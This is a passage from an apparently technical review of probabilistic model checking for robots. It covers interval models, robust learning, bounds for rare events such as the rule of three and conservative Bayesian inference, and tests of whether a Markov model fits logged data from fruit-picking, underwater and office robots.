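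For systems that move through continuous space, the engineer first divides the space into cells and treats each cell as a state. If the dynamics are linear and known, and only the noise is unknown, Bahmani and colleagues report that with enough samples, every range is either exactly zero or entirely above zero. If the dynamics are nonlinear and unknown, and the engineer knows only a limit on how fast they vary, some ranges may include both zero and positive values.

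Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the transition probabilities without assuming any form for the dynamics or the noise. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six, compared with 4 times for simple counting. Their guarantee is also weaker than a finite-sample one. It is asymptotic, so it applies only as the data grow without limit and does not certify a range from a particular sample.

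### Tools and running times

In 2024 Suilen and colleagues wrote that tool support for robust models was still limited. PRISM and Storm could both check basic interval MDPs. PRISM made such models easier to write, while Storm had better support for parametric ones. A third tool, IntervalMDP.jl, is written in Julia. Schnitzer and colleagues have since built their method into PRISM, and Bahmani and colleagues have published their own program.

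Bahmani and colleagues tested it on stable models of a drone and a space shuttle. The largest drone model had only 2,430 states but 14.9 million transitions, because noise can carry the drone from one cell into thousands of others. They compared two algorithms. The first runs value iteration from below and above, multiplying the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in each sweep so that they cannot get stuck. Its result is never above the true worst case and can be made as accurate as desired. The second fixes the transition probabilities, solves the resulting ordinary MDP by linear programming, recomputes the worst-case probabilities for that solution, and repeats until nothing changes. Its answer is exact apart from rounding. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds and took about as long in total as value iteration. Requirements such as "reach the target,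 stay there and never get stuck" were among the slowest to check.

The second algorithm avoids listing nature's extreme choices, which can be very numerous. If an action has 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, there are about 3.9 million extreme choices.

Systems with many components may still be too large to check as a whole. Mertens and colleagues extend assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies one component at a time, to models with uncertain probabilities. In their example, a sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. As long as that holds, the channel broadcasts a message with probability at least 0.8, and as long as that holds, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7. The 0.7 bound then applies to the whole system, and nobody has to build the joint model. They prove such rules for interval models in which nature can react to what has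 happened so far. The rules do not carry over directly if nature must fix its choices once and for all, a restriction that made no difference for a single robot.

### Learning with a robust policy at every stage

An engineer can compute a policy while still collecting data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that alternates between the two. The method assumes that the system's probabilities are fixed and that the engineer knows which transitions exist. Every uncertain transition starts with a probability range of almost 0 to almost 1. The program computes a robust policy and its worst case, and stops if the worst case is good enough. Otherwise it collects more runs, updates the ranges and starts again. The engineer can interrupt it at any time and still have a policy.

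While collecting data, the program follows the policy with the highest best-case performance. This leads the system to try little-known actions that might be good. The robust policy would avoid these actions, so the program would collect no data about them. Such exploration requires a simulator or a system that can fail without serious harm.

Suilen, Parker and colleagues tried two kinds of range. PAC intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which for counts gives the Okamoto bound. Linearly updating intervals apply the weighted average from Bayesian estimation to both ends of a range. If a range from p to q has a strength of n observations, and k of the next N visits take the transition, the new ends are (np + k)/(n + N) and (nq + k)/(n + N). The method uses a smaller n if the data fall outside the old range, so that new data correct the range faster.

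With a strength of 10, as in their experiments, 30 failures in 100 picks give a range of 0.273 to 0.364. This is half as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it has no confidence level. When N picks are processed in one batch, the range is roughly 10/(10 + N) wide, so it shrinks much faster than the statistical error. If the true failure rate is 0.30, the range contains it about 73% of the time after 100 picks and only about 10% of the time after 10,000. Although the range converges to the true value, a worst case computed from it is not a guarantee.

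PAC intervals do provide a guarantee, with two cautions. First, the formula in the 2022 paper divides the half-width of each interval by the number of transitions, which would make the ranges narrower in larger models. An engineer should instead divide the permitted error, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. Second, the program decides when to stop based on its results, so a guarantee for the stage at which it stops requires intervals that are valid at all stages together, such as the confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues.

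The experiments covered six small problems, including aircraft avoidance, a slippery grid with traps and a betting game, with 100 repetitions of each. Linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy soonest on all six, though PAC intervals were about as fast on some. On a chain of 30 states, both methods produced poor policies after a few unlucky runs but recovered within about 100 runs. UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm with much wider ranges, needed more than 100,000 runs.

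Point estimates often produced competitive policies, but they repeatedly overestimated how well those policies would perform on the true model. The worst-case estimates from all three interval methods were usually below the true performance.

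## Events too rare to have been observed

Counting past events works poorly for the events that matter most to safety, because a well-designed robot may never have caused one. Suppose an underwater robot has tried to clean mooring chains 1,000 times and has never damaged a chain or itself, so the observed frequency of damage is zero. A robot that causes damage once in 1,000 attempts on average would still have a 37% chance of the same record.

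### What a clean record shows

If each attempt causes damage with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n attempts without damage is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves the equation by taking logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and give it for n above 30. (The Clopper–Pearson interval also reserves part of its permitted error for the lower end, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.)

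For the underwater robot, the bound is 0.003 per attempt. Over a mission of 20 attempts, the chance of damage could therefore be as high as 1 − 0.997^20 = 5.8%. If the operator accepts at most a 5% chance per mission, the robot needs 1,169 attempts without damage to show that it meets the limit.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule becomes too pessimistic when an engineer applies it to several events and adds the results. If a model has ten kinds of damage, each with a bound of 0.003, the bounds add up to 0.03. But if the robot risked all ten kinds on each of the 1,000 attempts, then all 1,000 passed without damage of any kind, so 0.003 bounds the total. It is better to bound the combined event first and divide it into kinds only if the requirement needs them.

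The trials must also be independent. Suppose the robot made its 1,000 attempts on ten chains, and some chains are so corroded that any cleaning damages them. The attempts then count as only ten trials, and the upper bound on the probability of damaging a new chain is 26%.

### How many trials the safety standard would need

IEC 61508 grades a safety function by its probability of failure per demand if it is needed at most once a year, and by its rate of failure per hour if it is used more often or continuously. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists both sets of bands. The table adds the failure-free record needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function is below the upper limit of its band.

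| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Engineers can stage demands in a test rig, so demonstrating level 2, and perhaps level 3, is feasible for a function that is rarely needed. For continuous use, a hundred identical robots could accumulate 34 years of operation in about four months, but level 3 would take them 34 years. A single failure increases the number of demands or hours required by more than half. Level 3, for example, would then require about 4,700 demands.

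### Why the prior takes over

Adding earlier knowledge through a Bayesian prior appears to offer a way out. But with no events, the prior determines the answer: a guess p₀ worth n₀ observations becomes n₀p₀ / (n₀ + n) after n attempts without damage. The three priors below are all weak, worth one or two observations each:

| Guess and strength | Estimate after 0 events in 1,000 | Estimate after 300 events in 1,000 |
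|---|---|---|
| 0.5, worth 2 | 0.0010 | 0.300 |
| 0.5, worth 1 | 0.0005 | 0.300 |
| 0.001, worth 2 | 0.000002 | 0.299 |

The estimates for the common event agree to within half a percent, but those for the unseen event differ by a factor of 500. Two imaginary observations cannot justify choosing one of these priors over the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore use two estimators, one for events that have not happened and would happen at most once, and another for events that the robot meets regularly. Each gives a range for a rate in a continuous-time Markov chain, and a model checker for interval models can use that range.

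### Partial priors for one-off events

Experts can seldom justify a full probability distribution for a catastrophic failure, but they may be able to justify a few statements about it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), a forerunner of this work, gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of catastrophic failure from an unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The partial-prior estimator, BIPP, returns the lowest and highest estimates that these priors can produce.

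Its inputs are the time t during which the event could have happened but did not, and two or more ranges for the unknown rate λ, with a probability θᵢ for each range. A rate of λ produces no event in time t with probability e^(−λt). The estimate for any one prior is the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible rates after weighting each by its prior probability and by e^(−λt). Zhao and colleagues prove that the highest mean comes from a prior that puts all of each range's probability on a single rate λᵢ. The upper end of the result is therefore the maximum of

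Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt) θᵢ / Σ e^(−λᵢt) θᵢ

with each λᵢ somewhere in its own range. The lower end is the minimum of the same expression, and there each λᵢ lies at one end of its range.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the underwater robot causes damage at most 100 times per million hours of cleaning, gives 9% to a rate between 100 and 1,000, and leaves 1% for anything higher. The results, in events per million hours, are:

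| Hours without damage | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 551 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 212 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 139 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 104 | 300 |

After 1,000 hours, the most pessimistic prior has 90% of its probability at exactly 100, 9% at 1,000 and the last 1% at about 1,140. However long the robot runs, the highest mean never falls below 100, because the engineer's statement allows the whole 90% to be at 100. To support a lower figure, the engineer has to divide the lowest range further and defend a probability for each part.

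Zhao and colleagues also give closed formulas for robots with little computing power. With three ranges, the formula for the lower end chooses between two candidates, but the published condition for choosing is reversed. An engineer can avoid the error by computing both candidates and taking the smaller.

### A bound on the mean is not a bound on the rate

The range estimated by Zhao and colleagues contains the posterior mean under every admissible prior. Their theorem does not establish their claim that the range also contains the true rate, which can be well above a mean. In the example, the highest mean after 1,000 hours is 139 per million hours, but under some admissible priors there is still a 9% probability that the true rate is higher. A limit that the rate exceeds with probability at most 5% under every admissible prior would have to be about 830 per million hours, six times the highest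 mean.

Markov's inequality gives a cruder but simpler limit. A nonnegative quantity exceeds 20 times its mean with probability at most 1/20, so the true rate is below 20 × 139 = 2,780 with at least 95% probability under any admissible prior.

The mean is still a sensible figure for a single mission, because the probability of damage during the next h hours is at most h times the mean. A mission with 20 hours of cleaning therefore carries a risk of at most 0.28%, provided the engineer's three statements are sound. But an interval model checker assumes that its input ranges contain the true rates. If the requirement is about confidence in the rate itself, the engineer should compute a posterior confidence bound instead. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this for autonomous vehicles.

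### Sets of priors for regular events

An underwater robot often fails to clean a chain, so there is usually some data on those failures. The second estimator, IPSP, starts from the usual Gamma update for an event's rate, (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t), where λ₀ is a prior guess at the rate, t₀ is the observation time that guess is worth, and n is the number of events observed in time t. Experts may disagree about λ₀ and t₀, so IPSP accepts a range for each and returns the lowest and highest estimates over all pairs of values.

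The lower end of the estimate's range always uses the lowest guess, and the upper end uses the highest. The choice of t₀, the weight given to the guess, depends on the observed rate n/t. If that rate is above the lowest guess, the lower end uses the largest t₀, because giving the guess more weight pulls the estimate down. Otherwise it uses the smallest. The upper end uses the largest t₀ if the observed rate is below the highest guess, and the smallest otherwise.

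For example, experts expect 0.01 to 0.03 failed cleanings per minute and give this estimate the same weight as 100 to 300 minutes of observation. The robot then fails four times in 100 minutes, a rate of 0.04. The lower end of the updated range is (300 × 0.01 + 4) / 400 = 0.0175, and the upper end is (100 × 0.03 + 4) / 200 = 0.035. The observed rate lies outside this range because the experts' estimate carries at least as much weight as the data.

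With 400 failures in 10,000 minutes, the range narrows to between 0.0391 and 0.0399, although 400 events determine a rate only to within about 10% at 95% confidence. Like linearly updating intervals, the range has no confidence level. It measures only how much the choice of prior still affects the estimate, and its width would be zero if the experts had agreed on one prior.

### An underwater robot that revises its plan

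Zhao and colleagues tried both estimators on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects six chains securing floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet. An attempt can succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage. After a failure, the vehicle either tries again or skips the chain, and a skipped chain may require another mission.

A plan specifies which of the remaining chains the vehicle will clean if they need it. An admissible plan must keep the probability of mission failure at or below 5% and its expected energy use within the remaining battery charge. The vehicle picks the admissible plan that cleans the most chains, breaking ties at random. Before every cleaning attempt, it updates the rates and rechecks the plans.

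The vehicle needed three attempts to clean chain 3. All eight plans that included cleaning it were admissible at first, so the vehicle chose to clean all four remaining chains. After the first attempt failed, one plan exceeded the energy limit, and the best of the remaining seven cleaned three chains. After the second failure, two more plans exceeded the limit. The vehicle again chose to clean three chains, and the third attempt succeeded. In a supplementary experiment, a fourth attempt would also have broken the 5% limit, so no admissible plan was left and the vehicle skipped the chain.

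Each failed attempt shrinks the set of plans in two ways. It uses energy, and it adds time without a successful cleaning, which reduces the lower bound of BIPP's estimate of the success rate. The vehicle's expected time on the chain then increases, and with it the exposure to damage. Surviving the attempt is evidence that damage is rare, but Zhao and colleagues explain that the estimated success rate declines much faster than the estimated damage rate.

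In the prior for damage, the experts' statements at their base values assigned 88% probability to rates up to 10⁻⁸, 10% to rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and the remaining 2% to higher rates with no upper limit. After ten units of time without damage, the highest posterior mean is about 0.00075, or 75,000 times 10⁻⁸, and nearly all of this comes from the 2%. If the experts could rule out rates above 0.0001, the highest mean would fall to about 0.000002. Even a loose upper limit may therefore be more useful than further precision about the lowest range.

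Almost all the computing time went to the model checker, PRISM-PSY, rather than to the estimators or to choosing a plan. Over ten runs, the times for each chain varied little, and Zhao and colleagues judged them reasonable for this mission. The vehicle had 64 combinations to analyse at the first chain, and the number halved at each chain after that. With 20 chains it would start with more than a million, so a longer mission would need a better search. The study shows the calculation can run during a mission, but it was a simulation with priors the researchers chose, so it does not test whether the ranges contain a real vehicle's rates.

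### Conservative Bayesian inference

BIPP extends conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessing safety-critical software. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds which prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer. Conservative Bayesian inference usually works with the probability of failure per demand and assumes that demands are independent.

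The caution is expensive. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many demands a program must face before an assessor can claim a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 correctly. They compare a uniform prior with the worst prior that agrees with it on the probabilities of just three ranges (below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above):

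| Failures observed | Demands, uniform prior | Demands, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The worst prior requires ten times as many demands when there are no failures, and between five and six times as many when there are some. If there are only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

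Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is relative. The worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so an assessor cannot reuse the same cautious prior for different claims. They also cite earlier work on what to do after a failure. Once the fault has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. This matters for BIPP, which assumes that engineers modify the robot after a major failure and that the event has therefore never happened to the current version.

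With a strong prior belief, the method can require less data than the rule of three. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. Before seeing any operating data, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor errs at most about once in ten billion decisions. To become 95% confident that it errs less than once in a million, the assessor only needs to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. By their formula, this takes about 750,000 error-free decisions, compared with three million under the rule of three, and the difference comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence.

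After one error, a less detailed log can support a more optimistic conclusion, even when the assessor uses it conservatively. The monitor can err by braking needlessly or by failing to brake when it should. Suppose the log records one needless braking, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error probability. A sceptic may then hold that a reliable monitor would almost never brake needlessly, so the error must have come from an unreliable one. Confidence falls to zero and never recovers. If the log does not give the type of error, the sceptic cannot make this argument, and the calculation allows confidence to recover. With evidence for a minimum probability of each kind of error, confidence can recover in both cases.

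The independence assumption may be the weakest part of these calculations. Successive decisions by a vehicle's monitor concern almost the same traffic scene, and Salako and Muhammad concede that independence is at best approximate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative inference to tests that may be correlated. The 2025 article reports that small departures from independence can significantly change the results of such work.

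### Making rare events happen more often

Simulation can produce events that a robot has never encountered, but ordinary simulation produces them only at their natural frequency. If damage has a probability of one in a million, about 100 million runs are needed to observe it 100 times. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose damage happens only in a strong surge, surges affect one attempt in 10,000, and one surge in 100 causes damage. If half of the simulated runs include a surge, 20,000 runs will produce about 100 cases of damage. Each is counted as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a case, so the total is about 0.02 cases in 20,000 runs, which matches the true probability of one in a million.

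The accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and the assumed frequency of surges. If surges are ten times as common as the engineer believes, damage is also ten times as common as estimated. The method also does little to help estimate damage from causes that the engineer did not think to make more common. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that importance sampling and related methods for finding rare, critical traffic scenarios typically require validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified priors.

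Stress testing uses the real robot under difficult conditions. If the robot completes 300 attempts in strong surges without damage, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of damage per attempt in a surge. If surges affect one attempt in 1,000, they contribute at most 0.00001 to the overall probability of damage per attempt. Establishing that bound from ordinary attempts would take 300,000 of them without damage. The calculation assumes that surges in the test tank are at least as severe as those at sea. It also requires their frequency at sea, without which the test gives no overall probability. Damage in calm water needs a separate bound.

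Operators can also limit exposure while they have little evidence of safety. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a vehicle first operates for a short period that the existing evidence can justify. Safe operation during that period supports a longer one. The first period still depends on prior beliefs, and each extension assumes that the vehicle will meet conditions similar to those in which it has already operated safely.

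## Checking that the model's states and structure fit the real system

Confidence intervals, robust verification and cautious priors all deal with probabilities that the engineer does not know exactly, but they assume that the model's states and its list of possible transitions are correct. If either is wrong, more data can narrow the range around a wrong answer.

### Errors that more data does not reduce

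A model can lack an important state. *Autonomous Strawberry Picking Robotic System (Robofruit)* (2023), which describes field trials of a harvesting robot, distinguishes several ways a pick can fail. In a position failure, the gripper does not grasp or cut the stem. In a validation failure, the robot cuts the stem, but its software does not confirm the pick and the fruit never reaches the punnet. Gerasimou and Zhao's six-state model sends every failed pick to s2, from which the robot may try again. But after a validation failure, the fruit is no longer on the plant, so a retry cannot succeed.

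Other missing states have nothing to do with the task. STRANDS was a European project that ran mobile robots in offices and a care home for weeks at a time. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) lists what ended the seven runs of 2015. A decorator switched one robot off, bugs in the project's own software ended two runs, and faults in other software or hardware ended four. The robots planned their routes with an MDP that covered only how likely they were to get from one place to the next and how long it would take, so no calculation on that model could have predicted that a decorator would switch a robot off.

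Missing transitions cause similar errors. Wang and Wei warn that sparse or biased logs can make reachable states look unreachable. A model can also apply a label when the event it names has not happened. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a delivery robot that asks the sender to put an object in its basket and press a button. In the model, a button press means the object is in the basket. If the sender presses the button but forgets the object, the robot sets off with an empty basket, and the model still counts a delivery when the receiver presses the button.

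A model may also treat events as independent when they have a common cause. Lacerda and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated robot that must visit three rooms, each with a door that is open with probability 0.9. The robot succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Suppose that in a real building a caretaker locks all three doors one day in ten. Each door is still open 90% of the time, but the robot now succeeds with probability 0.9. Recording each door separately would not reveal the difference, however long the recording lasted.

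Finally, the data may come from conditions unlike those in which the system will work. In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues modelled a drone that searches for objects and carries them to a deposit site. They took the probabilities and durations from small simulations of single actions. For a mission with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116 million states and gave a probability of success between 0.679 and 0.761. The range comes from rounding durations down and up to whole numbers, and does not account for any difference between the simulator and a real drone. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to prove a link between the simulation and the abstract model so that they could draw conclusions about the actual system, but left this to future work. That proof would still not show whether the simulation matches the drone.

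### Hidden history

An abstraction hides history when it puts situations into one state although different things tend to happen next. The STRANDS robots tried to recover whenever navigation failed, and Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no further failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel:

| Failure | Recovery attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 325 | 54% |
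| No valid path | 1,700 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 6% |

A model with a single "navigation failed" state would give all of these the average, 39%, which would be far too optimistic for a robot stuck on carpet.

The fruit-picking robot's retries may also fail more often than its first picks. The strawberry harvester, for example, failed more often when other fruit or leaves covered its target. Suppose the first pick fails with probability 0.2 and every retry with probability 0.7, while a = 0.95 and c = 0.80 as before. On average, 10,000 fruits then lead to 9,500 first picks with 1,900 failures, and 3,085 retries with 2,160 failures. An engineer who pools the first picks and retries gets b = 4,060 / 12,585 = 0.323.

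| Quantity | Model with b = 0.323 | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Average time per fruit | 5.06 s | 5.06 s |
| Probability of success after one failed pick | 0.682 | 0.487 |
| Probability of success if the robot never retries | 0.644 | 0.760 |

The overall figures have to agree because of how the engineer estimated b. In the log, the robot reaches s2 only by failing a pick, so the average number of visits to s2 per fruit equals the average for s1 multiplied by the fraction of picks that failed. Similar equations hold for every other state. The model uses exactly these fractions as its probabilities, so its expected visits satisfy the same equations. The equations have only one solution, so the expected visits equal the averages in the log. The robot enters "fruit collected" at most once per fruit, so the average number of visits to that state is the success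 rate. Expected time and energy are weighted sums of visits, so they agree as well.

This argument works for any log of completed runs, even if the robot's behaviour depends strongly on its past. Checking the model's success rate against the log that produced it therefore compares a number with itself. Checking it against a new log tests only whether the two logs have similar success rates.

The errors in the other rows can lead to bad decisions. In the model, the robot needs an average of 5.93 seconds per fruit collected, whatever it does after a failed pick, because a retry has the same prospects as a new fruit. In reality, it needs 5.93 seconds under the current policy but only 4.57 if it always moves on after a failed pick. If the orchard has more fruit than the robot has time to pick, and ignoring travel between fruits, the robot could collect 30% more per hour by never retrying.

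A confidence interval for b does not reveal the problem. After 10,000 picks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.314 to 0.332, which excludes both real failure rates.

### Comparing next steps and waiting times

The Markov property is an assumption that an engineer can test. The simplest test is to group the visits to a state by what came before and compare what happened next. In a log of 100 picks, about 75 would be first tries, with 15 failures, and 25 would be retries, with 18 failures. If both kinds of pick had the same failure rate, a difference this large would have a probability of about two in a million under a standard chi-squared test. A log of 100 picks is therefore enough to detect this error, although it was too small to show whether the robot meets the grower's requirement.

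The engineer has to sort the picks by enough of the robot's history. The state before a pick is always s0, so sorting by that state alone shows nothing. The difference appears only when the engineer checks whether the robot came to s0 from s2. A larger model needs many such comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about 50 in 1,000 will be false alarms. A stricter level for each comparison reduces that number. With a very large log, the test may also detect differences too small to matter. To check whether a difference matters, the engineer can split the state, run the model checker again and see whether the result changes.

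Exact counts do not work for continuous measurements such as position and speed, because the same value rarely occurs twice. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) propose a test for this case in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. They train one learning algorithm to predict the next measurement from the present one, and another to predict the previous measurement from the present one. Under the Markov property, the past does not help predict the future once the present is known, so the errors of the two predictions should be uncorrelated. The test checks this over many time gaps. In theory, the expected correlation is zero even if only one algorithm is accurate, which protects the test against some of the bias of machine learning.

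The test is valid only if the robot chose its actions from the present state alone while it recorded the log. A robot that gives up after two failed picks violates this condition, unless the state includes the number of failures. The process must also be stationary, so a robot whose gripper wears out during the recording may fail the test for that reason.

Shi and colleagues also use the test to choose the state. They begin with the present measurement and add earlier measurements and actions, one step at a time, until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that stopping too early may make the policy suboptimal, for example when the model has two steps of memory and the system has three. Adding too many steps makes the learned policy noisy. If the test still rejects after many steps, Shi and colleagues recommend a partially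 observable model, because no fixed number of past measurements is enough in a partially observable system. The test may also fail to reject because it had too little data.

A graded measure would show engineers how serious a violation of the Markov property is. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) uses a random forest, a flexible prediction method, to predict the next observation from the present observation and action. A simpler regression then predicts the remaining error, once with two earlier observations and once without them. The score is the fraction by which the earlier observations reduce the regression's error, so it should be near 0 if the Markov property holds.

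A low score is weak evidence that a model is sound. Mysore tested the score on simulated control tasks by adding noise that carried over from one step to the next. The score rose with the strength of the carry-over, as it should, in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, but fell in 8. Mysore attributes this to the random forest, which learned the noise pattern itself in tasks with few measurements and left no pattern for the regression to detect.

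An engineer should test the Markov property on data from the policy that the system will actually use, because the result can depend on the policy. In another of Mysore's experiments, the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the velocities hidden from the controller. The score was 0.42 when a trained policy controlled the cart, but 0.002 when the actions were random. The hidden velocities did matter, since the trained policy earned 43 points out of 500 without them and all 500 once it could also see two earlier observations.

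Waiting times provide a further check. In a Markov chain, the chance of going round a loop once more is the same each time, however often the system has already done so. The fruit-picking model and the true process differ clearly in this respect:

| Tries started, per 1,000 fruits | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second | 245 | 152 |
| Third | 60 | 81 |
| Fourth | 15 | 43 |
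| Fifth | 4 | 23 |

Both columns average about 1.32 tries per fruit, but the robot needs five or more tries on a difficult fruit six times as often as the model predicts. This matters for any requirement about deadlines or battery charge. In a continuous-time chain, the corresponding check is whether the times spent in a state follow an exponential distribution, which has a standard deviation equal to its mean.

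### Predicting new runs

The tests so far cover single steps. An engineer can also test the predictions the model was built to make, using runs that were not used to estimate its probabilities. These predictions should start from intermediate states. From s2, the model gives the robot a 0.682 probability of still collecting the fruit, but the true probability is 0.487. About 50 new fruits with a failed first pick would usually be enough to reveal the error, and the robot would encounter that many in about 250 attempts. Each fruit should count only once, because repeated failed picks on the same fruit are not independent evidence.

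The choice of which runs to hold back also matters. If a log covers five orchards and the engineer sets aside a random fifth of the fruits, the test runs come from the same trees and weather as the rest. Setting aside one whole orchard instead shows how well the model carries over to a new orchard, which is what a grower there needs to know.

The most demanding test is to change the robot's policy and compare the model's prediction with the result. If the robot never retries, the model predicts that it will collect 64.4% of fruits, but it will actually collect 76.0%. Testing the new policy on around 125 fruits would usually reveal this error. Some policy changes are less informative. If the robot always retries, the model predicts 92.8% and the true figure is 92.2%, and it would take many thousands of fruits to detect such a small difference.

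Some errors appear only under a new policy. Suppose a farm worker operates the robot remotely and has it retry only when the fruit is in plain view. The retries in the log will usually succeed. A model that separates first tries from retries will also predict new runs correctly from every state, as long as the same worker makes the decisions. But if the engineer makes the robot retry every time, it will also go after hidden fruit, and retries will succeed less often. No analysis of the log can show this unless the log records what the worker saw. Where failures are dangerous, the engineer can test the new policy on a few supervised runs before relying on the prediction.

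### Repairing the model

If history matters, the usual remedy is to include it in the state. The fruit-picking model needs separate copies of s0, s1 and s2 for retries, for a total of nine states. With failure rates of 0.2 for first attempts and 0.7 for retries, it then gives the correct value for every quantity in the example. However, each estimate is then based on less data. With 18 failures in 25 retries, the 95% interval for the retry failure rate is 0.51 to 0.88.

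When waiting times are too regular for a Markov chain, the engineer can similarly replace one state with a series of stages that the system passes through in order. The standard deviation of the total time equals the mean with one stage, but falls to a fifth of the mean with 25 equal stages. *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, 2022) uses such a series to model a sensor sending its data to an underwater vehicle. The model divides the data into chunks, and matches the real transfer more closely as the number of chunks increases.

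Sometimes the missing information is not in the log. A partially observable MDP can represent it as a hidden state, but such models are much harder to solve. An alternative that takes less computation is to keep the small model and use a probability range wide enough to include every situation that the state combines. If the engineer knows that picks fail with probability 0.2 to 0.7 depending on circumstances, robust verification gives a probability of success between 0.609 and 0.896. These bounds are valid despite the hidden history, because robust verification allows the failure rate to differ at each visit, but they are too wide to show whether the robot meets the grower's requirement of 0.85.

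An engineer can account for missing states by adding one called "stopped for any other reason" and estimating how often the system enters it, without listing the causes. In 2015 the STRANDS robots had seven run-ending failures in about 62 days of operation. At that rate, a one-day mission has roughly an 11% chance of ending in a way that the route model does not describe. This estimate is rough, but it is better than leaving the state out, which sets the chance to zero.

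### Predictions and outcomes on deployed robots

Probabilistic model checking had its longest practical test in the 2010s, on the STRANDS robots. Over four deployments, the robots worked for 104 days, covered 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks. The longest run lasted 28 days. Whenever a robot travelled between two points on its map, it logged whether it arrived and how long the trip took. Software turned these logs into probabilities for each time of day, and the model checker PRISM used them to compute a policy. For a delivery task in an office building of more than 2,000 square metres, Lacerda and colleagues report a model with 10,976 states. The robot could build and solve this model and translate the policy into commands in under seven seconds.

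Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues, who worked on the navigation predictions, write in *Now or later* that a robot's plan "can only be as good as its predictions about the world". Hawes and colleagues measured how long the robots kept running and how much of that time they spent on tasks, but did not compare predicted with actual navigation success. That comparison would have needed little data, since about 400 journeys are enough to estimate a success rate near 0.9 to within 0.03.

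The project did test another learned model on later data. The robots grouped the paths that people walked through an office, then had to identify which group a new path belonged to from its first fifth. With one week of training data, they scored 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and wrong identifications. With five weeks of data, they scored 0.53 on the following week's paths. In the care home, a robot also learned when and where people wanted to use its information screen. Successful interactions per day increased, but Hawes and colleagues point out that they had no control group.

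In the underwater trial, Budd and colleagues sent a small vehicle into Loch Ness to collect data from five sensors. Such a vehicle's estimate of its position is often off by roughly 10% to 30% of the distance travelled. Budd and colleagues therefore defined the underwater states by which sensors the vehicle could communicate with, rather than by its position. They estimated the transition probabilities by running a simulator many times for each leg of the route. In both simulation and the loch, the resulting policy outperformed hand-designed rules of the kind used before.

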